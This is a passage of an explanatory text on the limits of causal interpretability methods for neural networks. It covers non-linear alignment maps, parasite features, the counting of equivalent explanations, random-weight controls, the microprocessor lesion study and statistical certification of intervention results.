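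There are four assumptions besides the network solving the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may give two different inputs the same activations. At every layer, each possible output must have some activation vector that produces it. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored.

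The proof first constructs the map so that it turns the layer's activations for each input into a list of coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the input. Each coordinate therefore determines the value of any variable the algorithm might compute, so the researcher can assign S to one coordinate and leave the rest unused.

A swap puts the source's code in one coordinate and leaves the base's code in the others. No single input produces this mixture, so it can stand for any activation vector. The proof uses one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In the addition example, the mixture of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 6, 9) would stand for a vector that produces 13. The swap then gives the predicted output, but the map has done the addition. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

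This shows that a map exists but not that it can be found in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained maps on the hierarchical-equality task, testing both rotations and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks. With rotations, they found the two comparisons easily in the early layers of a small network but much less well in the third. With the non-linear maps, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The most complex map scored above 80% even on a network with random weights.

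They also tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task. The hypothesised algorithm uses a single variable, whether the name order is ABAB or ABBA, to choose the answer. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with them too. Untrained models of every size gave an IIA of 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly from the start of training.

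These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But the trained maps could not fit every algorithm. For hierarchical equality, Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried one that copies the first object and computes the answer from the copy, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They suggest that their reversible networks were too small, since the activations seemed to contain the first object.

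### Restricting the map, or testing it on new cases

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This gave more sensible results on the indirect-object task, where the linear map's IIA rose roughly as the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy did. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on these grounds. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

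A linear map can also miss variables that a network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector stores the symbol and the vector's size stores the symbol's position, so no linear subspace isolates one position from another. At the time, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

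They propose a different remedy. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if any suitable map exists, because the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, suppose a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and DAS finds the variables it uses to compare them. If those variables still work when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars, the algorithm explains the model's behaviour beyond the inputs used to find it. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer such variants correctly.

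The non-linear maps had low IIA on the indirect-object task when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. They had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set was not strict enough to reveal this failure.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Swapping B in the rival three-feature network gave an IIA of only 37.5%, because the network doesn't use B. But we can apply an invertible linear map that replaces A and B with the coordinates u = B and v = A − B. Swapping u while holding v fixed now changes A as well as B. With A = 1 as the base and A = 3 as the source, u becomes 2 and v stays at 1, so A becomes 3 and C becomes 4, as predicted. The output matches the prediction for 14 of the 16 pairs, and for all the remaining pairs if we leave out A = 0 as a base.

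The swap takes the source's value from B, which doesn't affect C, and changes the output through A, which does. The high IIA would wrongly suggest that the network uses B. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same problem in language models. A parasite feature joins two directions that are unrelated in the model's computation, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that steers the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can join such directions if the groups are far enough apart, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

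The first test used a rule that no competent English model should follow: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, DAS found a variable in Pythia-1B that appeared to carry gender and strongly controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations had some effect but were much less reliable.

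The second test was more worrying because its hypothesis was plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. The benchmark MIB includes this carry as a variable that a model might use. If the model does use it, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching for the variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations failed, but searching with the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

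Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace the map had found. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it, though they caution that other components may have compensated, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. The geometry also suggested that the model does not normally use this subspace to compute the answer, since the direction that separated carry from no carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions could line up.

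A high IIA therefore needs at least an ablation test alongside it. The swap shows that changing the subspace is enough to change the output, while the ablation tests whether the model depends on that subspace.

### How many explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations would remain if a researcher could test every candidate. They trained a small network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made a nearly complete search possible. They used both common approaches. The first finds a circuit and then interprets it, and the second proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network.

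| Kind of explanation | Test it had to pass | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Gives every correct answer when run alone | 85 |
| Interpretation of a circuit as logic gates | Matches the recorded activations | about 45,500 |
| Location for one of two proposed algorithms | IIA of 100% | 159 |

The second row averages about 536 interpretations per circuit, partly because one neuron can be read as several logic gates. For example, ReLU(A + B) is 0, 1 or 2 when A and B are each 0 or 1. If 1 and 2 both count as "true", the neuron is an OR gate, but if only 2 counts, it is an AND gate. In a network with two copies of this neuron, either copy could be the OR and the other the AND.

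Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 algorithms, and the 159 locations included perfect matches for both. The count of interpretations is also too low because it leaves out gates spread over several neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further.

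Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its small final layers alone. This result extends the circuit count to a more realistic task, but not the counts of interpretations or alignments.

Only the last row of the table tests explanations by intervention. The first row tests whether a circuit gets the right answers, and the second uses recordings, so the large numbers in those rows are not evidence that interventions fail. But the 159 alignments show that many candidates can remain when only the final output is checked after a swap.

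This ambiguity also differs from Markov equivalence, which leaves open the direction of arrows between fixed variables, but which interventions can resolve. In the exclusive-or network, the weights show which neuron feeds which, but not which algorithm best describes the network. Interventions can show whether one chosen feature affects another, but they can't by themselves determine how to divide a network into variables.

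Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses to having several explanations. A researcher who only wants to predict or control the network may not mind. One who wants a single explanation needs stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for every component the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that preferring the simplest explanation was not enough.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

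If many interpretations fit one network, comparing two networks by their interpretations is unreliable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing the set of networks that could implement each interpretation. Under its definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An approximate version measures how far apart the two sets are.

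The Congruity algorithm estimates whether two models share an interpretation without identifying that interpretation. It makes variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the model's underlying algorithm unchanged. It then tests whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other accurately. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer, because the two models are then easy to tell apart, and near 1 if each is closer about half the time, because the models are then indistinguishable.

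Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on transformers with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count, and trained 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same solution had high scores. The sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting solutions, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

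On the indirect-object task, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity scores fit this split, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M solve the task in the same way, a researcher need only interpret the smaller one. One exception to the pattern was that Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

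Congruity relies on earlier circuit discovery to identify the components it can safely alter. If the circuit leaves out a backup component, altering that component may change the algorithm that the variant is supposed to preserve. Congruity would also count two models as different if they carried out the same steps but stored the variables in forms that no linear map connects.

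## Two controls: a network that has learned nothing and a chip whose wiring is known

The previous section described a search flexible enough to match an algorithm to networks that had learned nothing. Running a method on such a network is an easy way to find out how much of the method's output depends on training. A second check is to run the method on a system people already understand, such as a simple computer chip.

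### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in the fish's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance threshold by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The paper averages BERT's activations over each of 300 film reviews and correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with the reviewer's verdict. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5% level. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests and says they would probably not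 survive it.

A simple probe trained on the same random activations also predicts the verdict better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the probe can still learn to detect a word like "dreadful". But its accuracy doesn't show that BERT has learned anything about sentiment.

### Comparing a model with random copies of itself

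The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with new random weights. If T is the score of the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

For example, if three of 20 random copies score at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/21, or 0.19. If none does, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The test is valid for any number of copies, but p can't reach 0.05 with fewer than 19.

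The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. For this task, the random copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Training the layers therefore helped, but much of the apparent map was already in the embeddings.

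A layer may have learned something even if it fails to beat the random copies. BERT's advantage on film reviews grew in the later layers, though it never reached significance. The layers that failed on parts of speech do contain part-of-speech information, much of it passed on from the embeddings.

### Random networks have real wiring

Features in a network with random weights still affect one another. Suppose random weights turn the three-feature network into B = max(0, 0.8A − 0.5) and C = −1.3B. Setting B by hand changes C, so an algorithm that draws an arrow from B to C is right. If the score were the share of arrows that patching confirms, random copies could score as well as the trained network, and p would be large even if every arrow were correct.

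The control can therefore test claims that training produced some structure, but not claims about wiring. For example, it can test the claim that training led the arrows in a graph to join features with related meanings. Claims about training need this test because autoencoders also find apparently interpretable features in random transformers, according to work that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites. Meherab and colleagues compared their Causal Concept Graphs with random graphs, which is a different control because the features in both came from a trained GPT-2.

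Less drastic controls test narrower claims. Randomizing the weights of a single block tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. Randomly rotating a layer's activations keeps the information in them but mixes the neurons, so it tests whether individual neurons matter. Many of these controls take little compute, and none requires retraining the model.

An explanation can beat every random copy and still not be the only one that fits. A trained network could pass this test easily while the recordings fit both C = 2B and a direct connection from A. The paper treats this ambiguity as the deeper problem and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

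### Recording a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections. The reconstruction is accurate enough to run old video games, and Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

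Engineers describe the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using registers, which hold a few numbers, and an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would recover any of this hierarchy.

Recordings of single transistors were misleading. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting brightness. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet a model that treated 64 transistors as independent predicted their joint activity badly. Another method summarised the whole chip's activity as six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but they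 did not show how the chip processes an instruction.

### Granger causality between regions of the chip

Granger causality is a test for recordings made over time. It asks whether the past of X helps to predict Y when the past of Y is already known, by comparing two models:

Y(t) = Σ a_k Y(t−k) + error,

Y(t) = Σ a_k Y(t−k) + Σ b_k X(t−k) + error.

If the second model predicts Y clearly better, X "Granger-causes" Y. Jonas and Kording used the conditional version, which also includes the past of the other recorded signals in both models.

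Jonas and Kording ran the analysis on local averages rather than single transistors, because neuroscientists often record the average activity of a patch of brain. They averaged the switching of all the transistors around each of five places on the chip, giving less weight to those further away (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 500 micrometres), and then smoothed the averages over time. Two of the places were in the decoder, and the others covered the status bits, the registers and the accumulator, which is the register that holds results. For each game they used 100 stretches of one millisecond and looked 20 time steps back.

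Some of the arrows were right, such as those from the decoder to the status bits and from the registers to the accumulator. But for Donkey Kong the analysis linked the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

This tested Granger causality on blurred signals, and recordings from individual transistors might have given better results. But hidden common causes can mislead the method even when the recordings are sharper. Suppose L is a fresh coin flip at every step, X copies it one step later, and Y copies it two steps later. Then Y(t) always equals X(t−1), so X's past predicts Y perfectly, while Y's own past doesn't help. An analyst who hasn't recorded L would draw an arrow from X to Y, even though X has no effect on Y. The arrows between tokens that Song and colleagues found in Pythia also rest on prediction from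 the past, so they are open to the same objection.

### Disabling one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording also intervened. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

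(The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.)

Every transistor is part of some simple function, such as an adder, and a game fails if it uses that function while starting up. A researcher might therefore be wrong to conclude from the second row that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", and another game would give a different list. The 1,565 lesions without effect are also ambiguous, because another transistor may do the same job as the lesioned one, or the lesioned one may do something these games don't use at the start.

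The lesions established causal facts, but not the ones a researcher would want. Joshi and colleagues describe the same gap in interpretability. They distinguish claims about correlation, about the effects of an intervention, and about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, patching a layer can show that the layer affects refusals on the tested prompts, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may also produce refusals.

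In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half were worded in ways that could suggest more than the evidence supported. They call these mismatches potential gaps rather than errors because the ratings depended on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which readers interpret differently.

### What the chip implies for feature graphs

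The lesion study is a warning about coarse interventions more than about interventions in general. Starting a game uses much of the chip at once, and the only measurement was whether a picture appeared. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Researchers can do this with a language model by choosing two prompts that differ in one respect, as Marks and colleagues did with "The teacher" and "The teachers". They can also measure the effect on a later feature, not only on the final output.

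The chip also differs from a neural network in ways that limit the comparison. It has memory and feedback, while a forward pass has no loops. Its transistors are only switches, whereas researchers choose a network's features partly because they seem meaningful.

Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram, which was enough to simulate the chip exactly, but analysing the diagram with automatic methods did not reveal how the chip works. A feature graph could likewise have every arrow right and still explain little, particularly if it has tens of thousands of arrows. Jonas and Kording suggest that a good hypothesis would have helped, since someone who knows that a processor contains adders can look for one.

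Testing causal discovery on the chip requires knowing the direction of each causal link, which the wiring diagram doesn't show. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) determined these directions by disturbing single transistors and recording which others changed. It then trained a model on one part of the chip to infer causes in another. Like ablating one component of a network at a time, this method can miss backup components. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the chip as a dataset for evaluating discovery methods, alongside Causal Chambers, which provides physical measurements with a verified graph. InterpBench serves the same purpose for transformers.

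### Stopping a test early without cheating

Even on a well-chosen system, an analyst can run only some of the possible interventions. Asiaee addresses how much the analyst can learn from a limited number of them about an average score, such as interchange intervention accuracy. The analyst first states which inputs and interventions the average covers, then samples from them.

Researchers often check such results as they come in and stop when the score looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because every extra look is another chance to be wrong. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on with the guarantee

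P(the true average lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the analyst can check the results after every test and stop at any time, and the chance that at least one interval is wrong is still at most 5%.

The more efficient version works like a series of bets. Suppose we want to show that a network's results differ from a proposed algorithm's on fewer than 10% of swaps. We start with one unit of money and multiply it by 1.05 after every match and by 0.55 after every mismatch. If the true mismatch rate were 10%, the bet would be fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. At a higher rate, we would lose money on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most one in 20, so reaching 20 lets us reject a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. With no mismatches, this takes 62 swaps. Asiaee's simpler method, which ignores how little the results vary, would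 need about 890.

Asiaee compressed a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. At a 50% chance of a swap, agreement fell to 69%. A certificate therefore applies only to the interventions the analyst specified.

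The method also can't show which of several explanations is right. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads by restoring their normal activations on corrupted prompts. The method certified that all five recover at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name, after 102 to 118 samples. Asiaee says the method makes an estimate reliable but doesn't establish that an explanation captures the right causal structure.

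### Testing only where the candidates disagree

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of models that all fit the recordings, and first proves a limit on what recordings can do. If two models on the list disagree on a share d of the allowed interventions, any method that uses only recordings will be wrong about at least one of the two models on an average of at least d/2 of the allowed interventions. The three-feature network described earlier and its rival disagree whenever someone sets B to an abnormal value, so on those interventions d is 1 and the error is at least one half.

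Their algorithm, Interventional Separation Selection, looks for an allowed intervention for which the remaining models predict different results, tries it on the real system, and discards the models that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until no allowed intervention separates the remaining models. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining model then correctly predicts the result of every allowed intervention, including untested ones.

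Suppose the list contains four models from the family C = ReLU(t(2A − 2) + (1 − t)2B), with t = 0, ½, 1 and 2. If the analyst may set only A, all four models agree for every value of A, so the algorithm stops immediately. The certificate is correct but leaves t unknown. If the analyst may also set B, the patch used earlier (B at 0 while A is 3) separates all four models, so a single intervention leaves only one.

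Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks that take three handwritten digits in red or green ink as input. The first digit determines which of the other two the network must classify as large (5 or more) or small. In the recorded images, large digits are always red and small ones always green. Each digit has its own internal unit, which could follow any of four rules.

| The unit responds to | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
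|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the two middle columns, which never occur in the recordings. With three digits, there are 4³ = 64 candidate models.

Networks trained on such images learned to use colour. They answered correctly on every ordinary test image, but the explanation based on size mispredicted 52% of interventions that changed one or two properties. The algorithm never needed more than six edited images to certify its result for all such edits. Six is the fewest that any method can guarantee here, since each answer is only yes or no. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates by running every allowed intervention, and the certificates all held whenever the true model was on the list.

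When the true model is missing from the list of candidates, the certificate can be wrong without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten networks in which the pointing digit's unit correctly represented the digit's size, but the output ignored that unit and used a second route. In all 64 candidates, the output used the unit. They therefore all predicted the same result from changing it, and the algorithm never tested that change. Every certificate that covered changes to the internal units was invalid.

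Random tests are a good safeguard because they don't depend on where the candidates disagree. Twenty random interventions exposed 93% of the void certificates. If a certificate is wrong on 10% of the allowed interventions, 30 random ones will reveal the mistake about 96% of the time.

Listing the candidates would be much harder for a graph of autoencoder features. Khanzadeh and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows each variable's possible causes, and their networks have a separate unit for each digit. A feature with 20 possible parents has about a million possible sets of parents, before counting the ways the parents could combine.
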